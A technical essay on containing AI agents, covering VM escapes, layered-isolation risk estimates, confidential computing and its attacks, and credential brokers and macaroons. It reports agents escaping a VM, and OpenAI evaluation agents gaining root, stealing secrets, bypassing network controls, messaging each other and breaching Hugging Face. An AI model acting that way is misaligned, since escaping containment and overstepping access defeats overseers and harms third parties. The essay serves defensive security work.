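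Yibelo's team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its reasoning and put the API cost at less than $700. That figure excludes the team's own time and what other participants spent on failed attempts, but it still suggests that escaping a virtual machine no longer requires a government's budget.

### Januscape and other escapes

KVM had serious flaws of its own in 2026. Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), which became public in July, had been present for 16 years in the code that maintains KVM's copies of a guest's page tables on Intel and AMD processors. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) quotes Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered the flaw, as saying that a guest could trigger it with its own actions alone and corrupt the host kernel's data. Kim was most concerned about hosts that offer nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Google paid him $250,000,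 five times what Yibelo received.

A later flaw called Zapscape was in the same part of KVM and also required nested virtualization, according to GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM Flaw Could Let Privileged L1 Guest Code Escape*. Few coding agents need that feature, so operators lose little by turning it off. ITScape, another KVM escape, affected Arm processors instead.

Firecracker has also had a flaw in its virtual device code, listed in the US government's vulnerability database as NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). A root user in the guest could crash the monitor and, under additional conditions such as a custom guest kernel, might run code on the host.

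*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes the most direct test of an agent against a virtual machine. The agent attacked a full virtual machine built on QEMU and KVM and, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec, escaped three times in about 12 hours of work. The first escape used Januscape, and the second used flaws whose fixes hadn't reached the Linux distribution. For the third, the researchers had installed every available update, and the agent combined three previously unknown flaws with one that the distribution hadn't yet fixed. The result doesn't transfer directly to microVMs such as Firecracker, which give an attacker less to work with, but it shows that we can't assume a virtual machine will contain a capable agent.

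Hypervisors that aren't built on Linux can fail too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) reports that a researcher won $200,000 at the contest in May for running code across the boundary between customers on VMware ESXi.

### The chance of two failures

Let G be the event that an attacker takes over the guest kernel, and H the event that they then escape to the host. The chance of both is:

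P(G and H) = P(G) × P(H given G)

If an agent's code has a 50% chance of taking over its guest kernel, and a 2% chance of escaping the virtual machine once it has done so, its chance of reaching the host is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1%. In a container, taking over the kernel would be enough, so the virtual machine reduces the risk to the host by a factor of fifty.

The earlier formula for unpatched flaws gives a figure close to 2% if one usable escape becomes public each year and the operator installs the fix within a week. The chance that the host is exposed at a random moment is then 1 − exp(−7/365), or 1.9%. For an Intel or AMD server with nested virtualization switched on, three such flaws became public in 2026: PwnEscape, Januscape and Zapscape. At that rate, an operator who took two weeks to install each fix would be exposed about 11% of the time. Flaws that aren't public add to both figures.

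P(G) should often be 1 rather than 50%, because many platforms give the agent root in its microVM, and root can usually load code into the guest kernel without an exploit. Vercel's threat model sets P(G) to 1, which makes the total 2%. It is also unclear how much control of the guest PwnEscape requires. Linux's own security team rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE chose 8.8 because they assumed that an attacker needs some privileges in the guest. If an attack works without control of the guest kernel, strengthening that kernel won't prevent it.

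The second number must also be the chance of an escape *given* that the guest has fallen. If the guest and the host both run Linux, this can be well above the average chance of an escape, because one flaw may exist on both sides. Suppose that in 10% of guest compromises the attacker could use the same flaw against the host, and that the chance of escape is still 2% in the other 90%:

P(H given G) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118

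The total rises from 1% to 5.9%. Ten percent is probably too high, because exploiting most Linux flaws requires a system call, and a guest can't make one to the host. Flaws in packet handling are more plausible candidates, since a guest's packet may pass through the same code twice. But even 2% would nearly double the original 1% total.

Shared code also helps an attacker prepare. If the host runs the same version of Linux as the guest, the attacker can study its source and practise on a copy before attacking the real host, as the model in Vercel's internal test began to do. Shared code creates work for defenders too. When one family of Linux flaws became public in May, AWS (2026) had to prepare updates for products as different as container hosts, data-processing clusters and machine-learning notebooks.

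Differences in attackers' skill also make a break of both guest and host more likely, even if the two share no code, because attackers who break the guest are more likely to be the skilled ones who can also break the host. Suppose one attacker in ten is highly capable, with a 95% chance of breaking the guest and a 20% chance of then breaking the host, while the others have a 45% chance of breaking the guest and no chance of breaking the host. The average chances are still 50% for the guest and 2% for the host, which would give a 1% chance of breaking both if multiplied together. But the chance that a randomly chosen attacker breaks both is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.2, or 1.9%.

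An operator can lower this correlation by using different code on each side. gVisor does so to some extent, since its Sentry shares no code with the Linux kernel beneath it. Copy Fail's error in Linux's cryptographic code wouldn't be in the Sentry. Each side can still have its own flaws, though, and a capable attacker may find one in each.

### Guarding one kernel from the inside

A hypervisor can also protect parts of an operating system from that system's kernel by marking their memory read-only in the second-level page table, which the kernel can't change.

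Windows' virtualization-based security runs Microsoft's hypervisor beneath an ordinary copy of Windows. The hypervisor divides the system into a normal side, with the usual kernel and programs, and a secure side with a much smaller kernel. The normal kernel can't read the secure side's memory. A feature called memory integrity lets the normal kernel execute a page of its code only after the secure side has checked the signature, and never lets a page be writable and executable at once. Another feature, Credential Guard, moves certain stored login secrets to the secure side.

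An attacker who can already write to the normal kernel's memory then faces these limits:

| What the attacker tries | Result with both features on |
|---|---|
| Add unsigned code to the kernel, or alter its existing code | Fails, because the second-level table forbids it |
| Copy the login secrets that Credential Guard protects | Fails, though the attacker may still capture a password as the user types it |
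| Change the account or privileges of a running program | Usually succeeds, because this is ordinary kernel data |
| Read the user's files or another program's memory | Usually succeeds |
| Load a signed driver that has a known flaw | Succeeds unless Microsoft has blocked that driver |

Virtualization-based security makes it harder for an intruder to run their own code in the kernel and hide there, but it doesn't restore the rules that keep ordinary programs apart. An agent's sandbox depends mostly on those rules, which are stored as data. The hypervisor can make data read-only if it never changes, and Windows lets drivers request this. Landlock's rules could be protected this way because they don't change after creation. But each process's credentials, which point to its rules, do change as programs start and stop, so an attacker could alter the pointer without touching the protected rules.

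Android's protected KVM, or pKVM, puts a small hypervisor beneath the phone's Linux kernel and uses a second-level page table to control which memory that kernel can access. When Android starts a protected virtual machine, pKVM removes the machine's memory from the kernel's table. Someone who later compromises the kernel can't read or change that memory, provided the hardware also blocks devices from accessing it. They can still refuse to run the virtual machine, delete its stored data or feed it false input, and everything outside it is as exposed as on any other phone. The virtual machine's security also depends on pKVM, because only special processor features can hide a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor.

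### Does the problem just move down a layer?

A sceptic could object that none of this solves the original problem, because each layer's security still depends on the layers below it. King and colleagues' principle that the lower layer has the advantage applies at every step. The guest's confinement depends on the hypervisor, which on Linux includes the host kernel. The hypervisor depends on the firmware, which on most PCs and servers keeps some code running in a mode that the hypervisor can't inspect. All of it depends on the processor. In 2018 researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a group of Intel processor flaws through which a guest could read data belonging to the host or to other guests.

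A security rule depends on the layer that enforces it and the layers below, but not on the layers above. Enforcing a rule in a lower layer, such as the hypervisor instead of the kernel, therefore removes some of the conditions it depends on. The objection is correct that no layer makes the guarantee unconditional, but the layers would be worthless only if every condition were equally likely to fail or every rule depended on all of them.

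Suppose that, in some period, the guest kernel fails with a probability of 50%, the hypervisor and host kernel together with 2%, and the firmware and processor with 0.1%, all independently:

| Where the rule is enforced | What must hold | Chance that the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guest kernel | Guest kernel, host software and hardware | 1 − 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.999 = 51% |
| Host, outside the guest | Host software and hardware | 1 − 0.98 × 0.999 = 2.1% |
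| Hardware alone | Hardware | 0.1% |

The rule in the first row would have failed with a probability of 50.05% if the owner had run the same kernel directly on the hardware. Adding a hypervisor but leaving the rule in the guest makes the rule slightly less reliable, because more software can break it. The rule becomes more reliable only if the owner moves it out of the guest, as Vercel did with its network rules.

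Lower layers tend to be safer, though not always, because they can offer a smaller interface and change less often. A host kernel with a full network stack has only part of that advantage. Firmware is harder to inspect and slower to patch than Linux, but an attacker who needs a firmware flaw must find one for the target's type of machine, whereas a single Linux flaw may work on almost every server.

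The regress applies fully when the kernel is hostile, because the chance that the host fails is then 100% instead of 2%. The agent's data is safe only if something below the host, or on another machine, protects it.

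## Can an agent protect its own data from a hostile kernel?

An agent can protect its data from a hostile kernel only if something outside the kernel's control keeps its memory private. Encrypting the data in software is not enough, because the agent has to decrypt a document before working on it, and an intruder who controls the kernel can then read both the text and the key from memory. Researchers first used a hypervisor to keep that memory private, and processors from Intel, AMD and Arm now have features for this, which the industry calls confidential computing. These features largely stop an intruder from reading the agent's memory through the kernel. They offer much less protection against an intruder who gives the agent false answers, watches which memory it uses, restores old data or stops the agent from running.

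### What the agent has to lose

Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, survey confidential computing for agents. They point out that an agent accumulates sensitive material over many sessions, so one compromise can expose months of work. An agent on a hostile kernel could lose:

- keys, passwords and bearer tokens
- private documents, and any text the agent derives from them
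- its instructions, which an intruder can read, or alter to redirect the agent without changing its code
- its stored memory, the notes and records it keeps between sessions
- the integrity of its results, such as the code it writes and the commands it sends
- its availability, because the kernel controls whether it runs at all

### Overshadow, SGX and Haven

*Overshadow* (Chen, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypervisor that protects a program from the kernel of the virtual machine it runs in. The program reads and writes its memory normally. If the kernel accesses one of the program's pages, the hypervisor first encrypts the page and stores a digest of the encrypted data. The kernel can then move the page or save it to disk, but can't read it. When the program next uses the page, the hypervisor checks the digest and decrypts the page, or terminates the program if the encrypted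 data has changed.

Overshadow ran unmodified Linux programs on an unmodified Linux kernel. A small piece of code added to each program's address space copied system call arguments to memory the kernel could read. Simple system calls took three to five times as long as usual, but a large database still ran at more than 70% of its normal speed. For secrecy and integrity, the trusted computing base included the hypervisor but no longer the kernel. Chen and colleagues did not guarantee availability or address leaks through timing and patterns of memory use.

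Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) moved the protection into the processor. An enclave is a region of a program's memory that only the enclave's own code can use. The processor encrypts this region in main memory and blocks the kernel and the hypervisor from accessing it. The kernel still chooses which physical pages the enclave gets and when its code runs. Code in an enclave can't make system calls directly, so the rest of the program must make them for it.

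Most existing programs make too many system calls to fit this model. Haven, a 2014 system from Microsoft Research, put a whole Windows program in an enclave with a library operating system, ordinary code that handles most of the requests the program would normally make to the kernel. The library built the Windows 8 interface from a small set of operations, such as those for threads, memory and files, so Haven had far fewer results from the host to check. However, the enclave contained much more code, and a flaw in any of it could expose the data.

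Forough and colleagues consider SGX best for small, sensitive components, such as the code that handles an agent's keys. SGX is awkward for a full agent because its protected memory is limited and entering and leaving an enclave adds overhead.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects a complete guest, including its kernel, from the host. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. It also stops the hypervisor from mapping the guest's private pages into another program or replacing them. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is CCA. All three need some trusted software or firmware besides the processor's circuits:

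| Design | What keeps the data private | What runs inside the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Overshadow | The hypervisor | One program and a small layer of added code |
| Intel SGX | The processor | Part of a program |
| Haven on SGX | The processor | A program and a library operating system |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The processor and the firmware of its security coprocessor | A whole virtual machine |
| Intel TDX | The processor and a small software module from Intel | A whole virtual machine |
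| Arm CCA | The processor and a small monitor beneath the hypervisor | A whole virtual machine |

A company can move an agent and its Linux tools into a confidential virtual machine with few changes. But in tests in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), one of these machines took about 18 seconds to start, and SEV-SNP allows only about 500 on a server. Both are serious drawbacks for a service that starts an agent for each short task.

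Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory these processor features don't cover. Nvidia's H100 can encrypt the data it exchanges with the processor and keep the model and its working data in a part of GPU memory that the host cannot read. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which this reduced throughput by 4–8%. Many agents instead send their text to a model on a provider's servers. A confidential virtual machine around the agent doesn't hide that text from the provider. Hiding it would also require confidential hardware on the provider's side.

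Some designs save time by protecting only the most sensitive part of a model and running the rest on an ordinary GPU. Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack on one such design, which reused precomputed secret values. The attack recovered the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

### Attestation and the release of a key

Encrypted memory protects a user's secrets only if the user sends them to the right machine. The host's operator could start a modified agent, or run the agent in an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was confidential. The agent's software can't rule this out by asking the host, because the host's answer could be false. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a record of the software it loaded, lets someone on another machine check for both problems before sending any secrets.

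Suppose a company wants to give its agent the key to a folder of encrypted documents. A typical exchange has these steps:

1. The company builds the agent's virtual machine without any secrets in it and computes a digest of the software.
2. The host starts the machine, and the processor or its trusted firmware computes a digest of what the host actually loaded.
3. The company's key server, on another machine, sends the agent a new random number.
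4. The agent creates a pair of encryption keys in its protected memory and requests a report from the hardware. The report contains the digest, the firmware version, the random number and the agent's public key.
5. The hardware signs the report with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
6. The key server checks the signature and each of the values, then encrypts the document key with the agent's public key and sends it.

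The host can relay these messages but can't decrypt the document key. The random number prevents it from presenting an old report, and the public key inside the signed report prevents it from substituting its own. If the operator altered the agent's software before starting it, the digest would differ and the key server would refuse to send the document key. The initial digest often covers only the first software to load, so that software must check the rest of the disk before using it.

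A correct digest identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Forough and colleagues note that a model poisoned during training will pass attestation. A guest kernel with an unknown flaw will also pass. The key server also has to stop accepting the digests of old versions, or the host could start an outdated kernel and exploit a flaw that the company has since fixed.

The exchange depends on the hardware's signing key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive that key. An attacker with the seed could sign a report listing the firmware as fully updated, whatever the machine was running. A company that relies on these processors therefore can't treat such a report as sufficient proof that the firmware is up to date.

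### False answers from the kernel

A program whose memory is hidden from the kernel still acts on the values that the kernel returns from system calls. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed that a malicious kernel can exploit this even if it can neither read nor change the program's memory and controls only those return values. Such a kernel could make any Linux program that used the standard C function for requesting memory run code of the attacker's choice. The simplest victim program was four lines long, and the malicious kernel took only about 700 lines of additions and changes.

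They also found that a hostile kernel could make a common web server accept a recorded connection again by giving it a false process number and time. This could turn one money transfer into several. The server used the process number to keep its random values from repeating, so a defence that treated the number only as a label for the process would have missed the danger.

Checkoway and Shacham ran their experiments on ordinary Linux and stressed that they had not broken Overshadow itself. They concluded that this kind of protection suits specialized programs with a narrow, carefully checked interface to the kernel. A coding agent's compilers and package managers are close to the opposite, because they use a large part of the kernel's interface and their developers assumed the kernel was trustworthy.

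A hostile kernel can also give a program the wrong file. In *Towards Application Security on Untrusted Operating Systems*, Ports and Garfinkel describe a web server that asks for its home page and receives its own private key. Both files are genuine and correctly encrypted, so checking the contents alone would not reveal the swap, and the server could publish the key. They propose that a small trusted program record which contents belong to which file name.

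More generally, Ports and Garfinkel suggest letting the kernel perform an operation and checking only that the result is safe. *BesFS* (Shinde et al., 2018) applies a similar idea to files. It specifies a file interface for enclaves and gives a machine-checked proof, with 118 lemmas, that false results from the kernel cannot break the interface's safety. The proof covers files but not clocks, networks or the rest of the kernel's interface.

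In a confidential virtual machine, the agent's system calls go to the guest kernel, which is inside the protected machine, so the host no longer directly controls their results. The host still supplies the guest's disks, network packets and interrupts (signals that a device needs attention). *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites Heckler, a 2024 attack that broke confidential virtual machines with malicious interrupts. The guest must therefore check everything that comes from the host, but developers wrote many of its device drivers long before anyone expected them to need such checks.

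### What page faults reveal

An intruder can also learn secrets by watching how a program uses memory. The kernel manages an enclave's page tables even though it can't read the pages. If it marks a page as unavailable, the processor interrupts the program when it next uses that page and reports a page fault to the kernel, which then knows which page the program needed. If a program uses different pages for different inputs, the sequence of faults reveals something about the input.

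In *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), Xu, Cui and Peinado used this method to recover text from font-rendering and spell-checking software, as well as the outlines of images. Chen and colleagues had acknowledged in 2008 that patterns of memory use might reveal secrets "in extreme cases". The 2015 results showed that ordinary software leaks readable content this way, and an agent handles private documents with similar software.

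Later work made the observations more precise. Hahnel, Cui and Peinado (2017) presented two further channels in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems*, and other researchers showed that a kernel can track an enclave's page use without causing page faults. Confidential virtual machines face similar attacks because the host still controls when the guest runs. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) lists three attacks on TDX (TDXdown, TDXploit and T-Time) that rely on timing or on running the guest one instruction at a time.

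In good encryption libraries, memory use and timing don't depend on secrets, but it isn't realistic to write every tool a coding agent uses this way. Forough and colleagues add that the host can observe which tools an agent calls, when it calls them and how much data it transfers. That may be enough to reveal, for example, that a company is preparing a takeover.

### Old data and refusal of service

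Encryption prevents the host from reading or altering a stored file, but the host can still replace it with an earlier version. The old version decrypts correctly because it was once genuine.

Suppose an agent may spend $100 and records its purchases in an encrypted file. After it spends the money, the host restores the file from before the first purchase, and the agent spends another $100. If the host does this k times, the total can reach $100 × (k + 1), even though nobody has read or altered the agent's data. A host could also start two copies of the agent from the same file. Both would pass attestation, and each could spend $100.

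The usual defence is a version number that only goes up, stored where the host can't reset it. Overshadow's hypervisor kept such a counter outside the guest. An agent on a hostile server can keep one on another machine, which confirms the latest version and allows only one running copy. The agent must contact that machine before every action it must not repeat, so a network failure also stops the agent.

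No such defence exists against denial of service. The host can stop the agent, deny it processor time or block its network connection. An intruder can also choose when to do this, which makes it more useful than a simple crash. For example, the intruder could let an agent work normally and pause it just before it sends a warning about suspicious activity.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in late 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Their cost was low enough for a hobbyist:

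| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Less than €50 | Brief access to the motherboard of a server with DDR4 memory | Reads and changes SGX-protected memory; also defeats SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | An interposer in a server with DDR4 memory | Recovers SGX attestation keys by reading encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | An interposer in a server with newer DDR5 memory, and a modified kernel | Recovers the Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

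The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works, and the upper figure for WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a press report that the attack takes three minutes. The need for a modified kernel is no obstacle when the kernel is already hostile.

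*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic memory encryption. Under one key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. The original SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger method on servers to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. They report that Intel can't correct this by updating existing processors, so a fix needs new hardware.

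The vendors replied that they don't claim their products withstand physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged, and Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm gave a similar answer about CCA after Battering RAM. These replies fairly describe the vendors' documentation, and *TEE Anchor* notes that a large cloud provider's guarded data centres make such attacks harder. But guards don't protect against the operator who owns the building, and many customers buy confidential computing precisely because they don't want to trust the operator.

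An attacker can sometimes steal an agent's document key without physical access to the victim's server. With one extracted Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign attestation reports for unprotected software. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. An intruder with only software control of a guarded server could therefore redirect the agent's key request to an accomplice who has tampered with another machine. If the key server accepts any genuine processor, it will send the document key to the accomplice.

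A key server can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure locations. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or checks of a machine's location. The user then has to trust whoever vouches for the location as well as the chip's manufacturer.

### The kernel inside the boundary

A confidential virtual machine protects its memory from the host's kernel, but its own guest kernel, usually Linux, can read all of that memory. An attacker inside the virtual machine who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel can therefore read the agent's data. If a coding agent installs a malicious package, the package runs inside the virtual machine and can attack the guest kernel as it would on any other machine. The processor's memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because it covers the package's memory along with the agent's.

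Attestation won't reveal this, because the digest describes the software only as it was at start-up. The earlier estimate of 37% exposure to unpatched flaws also applies to the guest kernel, however good the memory encryption is.

Bodea and colleagues try to limit the damage in Omega, a system that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. AMD's processors can divide such a machine into privilege levels, with separate access rules for each page of memory. Omega puts a small monitor at the highest level and the software that manages agents and enforces their policies at the next. The agents run below both, so a compromised agent should not be able to change its own policy. But all the agents share that trusted software, so a flaw in it could expose them all. Omega's guarantees don't cover physical attacks, side channels or denial of service.

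A designer could instead keep the login key apart from the project folder, in an enclave or a second confidential virtual machine that never runs downloaded code and only signs requests. An intruder in the agent's guest kernel could then request signatures while the intrusion lasted, but couldn't copy the key and use it later. The project folder is harder to protect, because the agent has to read it in the same virtual machine where it runs the tests.

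### Attackers and properties

The following table assumes an agent in a confidential virtual machine, with encrypted storage and a key server that checks attestation properly:

| Attacker | Secrecy | Integrity of the agent's work | Protection from old data | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | Holds, apart from side channels | Holds | Holds | Depends on how the operator shares the server |
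| Intruder or operator who controls the host's software | Direct reading fails, but timing, sizes and patterns of use leak | Holds if the guest checks what the host supplies | Holds only with a counter outside the host's control | None |
| Operator who can also open the server | Fails on the hardware that researchers attacked | Not assured, because the attacker may forge attestation | Not assured | None |
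| Malicious code that takes over the guest kernel | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless another machine checks the version | None |
| Stranger who plants instructions in a web page | The agent may send the data out itself | The agent may follow the instructions | Unaffected | The agent may waste its time or budget |

The second row covers the usual hostile-kernel case. Its conditions are easiest to see in the example of the agent with one project folder and one package server. Suppose an intruder controls the software on the agent's host but can't physically open the machine.

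The project folder must reach the agent encrypted, with a check that ties each file's contents to its name and version. The intruder can then delete or withhold files, but can't read, alter or swap them. If a file arrives without such a check, the intruder can write anything in it, including instructions for the language model, and encrypted memory doesn't stop the agent from following them.

The clock is harder to protect. If the agent accepts the host's time, an intruder can set it back so that an expired certificate or a withdrawn permission appears valid. The agent can ask a trusted time server, which signs its reply together with a random number from the agent. A reply marked 12:00 proves that the time is at least 12:00, but the intruder may have delayed the reply by an hour. Some confidential virtual machines have a processor counter that the host can't alter. If the reply took r seconds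 by that counter, the true time is between 12:00 and r seconds later. The intruder can still pause the machine after the check, so the service that receives the agent's request should check the deadline itself.

The agent needs an encrypted connection to the package server that ends inside the virtual machine, where the agent's software checks the server's certificate. The random numbers for that connection should come from the processor, not the host. If the intruder falsifies an address lookup, the connection will then fail instead of delivering a malicious download. The intruder can still block a security update. Even if the intruder doesn't interfere, the package server may deliver a malicious package over a secure connection, and the agent will run it in the same virtual machine as the documents that the processor is protecting.

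## What still limits the damage after the kernel is compromised?

An attacker who controls a kernel can use every right on that machine, but that control alone doesn't let them change a rule that another machine enforces. A bank's server still refuses a payment above the account's limit, even if an intruder controls the computer that sent the request. The damage therefore depends on which rights were on the machine and what other machines let anyone with those rights do.

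### Combined authority

After a kernel compromise, the attacker has the combined authority of every program on that kernel, including the other agents and the backup and monitoring software. The attacker also gains the authority of any administrator who logs in while the attacker is there.

It also includes whatever those programs can reach elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) also describes what they did inside OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents that had gained root on a server through a known Linux kernel flaw moved from there to connected systems. In that day's intrusions, agents also obtained tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026),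 they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar intrusion. The intruder began on one data-processing worker, took over the server it ran on, collected cloud and cluster credentials there, and reached several internal clusters over a weekend.

### Three agents, one kernel or three

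A company might have three agents. One reads a private code repository and runs the project's tests. Another holds a deployment token, which lets it publish new versions of the company's website. The third holds a token for the support team's mailbox. The company can run them in three containers inside one virtual machine, where they share a guest kernel, or give each agent its own virtual machine.

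| What the attacker controls | Three containers on one guest kernel | One virtual machine per agent |
|---|---|---|
| The repository agent's code, still inside its sandbox | The repository | The repository |
| The guest kernel beneath that agent | The repository, the deployment token and the mailbox token | The repository |
| The host kernel | All three, and everything else on the host | All three, and everything else on the host |

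An attacker can do more with the three rights together than with each one separately. They can study the website's source code, publish an altered version, and delete customers' complaints from the mailbox before anyone reads them. They can also request password resets from other services and collect the reset links from the mailbox, which gives them access to accounts whose credentials were never on the machine.

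When agents share a kernel, the deployment token is at most as safe as the most exposed agent. Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising the kernel through the repository agent, which runs downloaded code, and a 1% chance through each of the other two agents, all independently. With one guest kernel, the chance of losing the deployment token is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 11.8%. If each agent instead runs in its own virtual machine, and an attacker has a 2% chance of escaping from each compromised guest, the chance of losing the token is about 1.2%. About four-fifths of that remaining risk comes from attacks on the deployment agent itself, and the rest comes from escapes from the other two guests.

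Separate virtual machines do not limit the damage if agents can still reach shared files or services. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed* describes SharedRoot, an attack on an assistant that ran in a virtual machine on a Mac. The product gave the guest read and write access to the Mac's entire file system, so an attacker with root in the guest could change the user's files without escaping the virtual machine. OpenAI's evaluation agents ran in separate containers but used the same credentials for a package server, where they left messages for each other.

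If the host kernel is compromised, it no longer isolates the guests from one another. A company that worries most about its website could therefore run the deployment agent on a different physical server.

### Permission checks and spending caps

A remote service checks each request against its own records, which the compromised machine can't edit. These checks can limit an intruder to the rights attached to the credentials they obtain, but no further. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent obtained a server's temporary credentials for Kubernetes, the software that managed the company's containers. OpenAI reports that Kubernetes let the agent read the entries for that server and the container the agent was in, but refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent found a token that let it read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's access-management tool, and used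 that secret to gain administrator-level read-only access to a cluster.

The server must also check whose record a request would change. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, discusses an agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. The agent was allowed to call the cancellation function, and the gym's server never checked whose reservation it was cancelling. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) recommend giving a support agent a tool tied to one customer instead of a tool that accepts any customer's number. After a kernel compromise, the attacker can rewrite a tool that runs on the agent's machine, so this helps only if the server ties the agent's credential to that customer.

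Spending caps work similarly. If a payment company limits an agent to $100 a day, an intruder can't raise the limit by changing the agent's software. But if the cap resets at midnight, an intruder with access from 1 p.m. on Monday until 1 a.m. on Wednesday can spend up to $300, because those 36 hours fall on three calendar days. The cap must also apply to the account as a whole. If each token has its own $100 limit and the agent can create new tokens, the total has no limit.

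A cap on spending or on the number of requests does little to limit how harmful each request is. One deployment a day is enough to publish a malicious website.

### Firewalls on separate hardware

A firewall on another machine can still block forbidden destinations after both the guest and host kernels are compromised. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, so it still works if the guest kernel is compromised, but can't be relied on if the host kernel is.

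On 9 July an OpenAI agent gained root on the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI says its outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then exploited flaws in Artifactory, the package server its sandbox was allowed to contact, and used that server's internet access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that if an agent can take over a service it is allowed to contact, it can reach whatever that service can reach.

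For the agent with one project folder and one package server, a firewall that permits only the package server is a strong limit if that server holds a fixed set of packages and has no other connections. The limit is much weaker if the server fetches new packages from the internet on request. The firewall can also have flaws. Smalley reports that the weakness AIR found in Vercel's filter was in how it handled the certificates that identify websites.

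The compromised machine must also not have credentials that can change the firewall's settings. OpenAI's agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. The cloud service was working normally and accepted the requests because the credentials permitted them.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the real passwords and tokens. The agent inside the sandbox sends a request with no credential, or with a placeholder. The broker checks that the request is going to an approved service, adds the real credential and forwards it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how a relay on the host does this for Docker's agent sandboxes, replacing the placeholder in each request with the real credential. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* cites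 similar designs from Anthropic, Vercel and Cloudflare.

An intruder in the guest kernel then finds only the placeholder, which is useless on another computer. An intruder in the host kernel can read the memory of a broker running on that host, so the secret stays hidden only if the broker runs on another machine.

Hiding the secret doesn't prevent its misuse. Ubl and Arora note that code in the sandbox can still make unexpected requests with the credentials while the system is running. The broker can't distinguish an intruder from the agent, because the intruder controls the agent's machine and whatever the agent uses to identify itself. If the mailbox agent is allowed to read every message, the intruder can request every message and keep the copies.

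A broker can reduce the damage by limiting which requests it carries out, and how fast. If the mailbox contains 50,000 messages and the broker releases at most 200 an hour, an intruder caught after six hours has copied at most 1,200, or 2.4%. For deployments, the broker could accept only versions that a separate build server has signed, or ask a person to approve each one. That person needs to see the actual changes on a device the intruder doesn't control, because a compromised machine could display one version and submit another.

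A broker also simplifies recovery. Unless the broker was compromised too, the intruder has no copy of the secret to use elsewhere, so the owner can disconnect the compromised machine without having to replace the secret.

### Macaroons

Many services offer only broad tokens, but an agent often needs just a small part of what a token allows. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a bearer token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and the service accepts a request only if all of them are true.

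The method uses an HMAC, a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Someone without the key can't produce the right code, and can't work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose a deployment service has a secret root key K and issues a macaroon with a random identifier, id. It computes a signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

The company's launcher receives id and s₀. It wants to give the deployment agent access to one project for a short time, so it adds two caveats and computes a new signature for each, with the previous signature as the key:

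s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "project = website")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time before 14:15")

The agent receives the identifier, the two caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the next key. To remove the time limit, it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the signature it received, and checks each caveat. If a token has two time limits, both apply, so a later caveat can shorten the token's life but not extend it, as Madden (2024) points out in a talk on macaroons.

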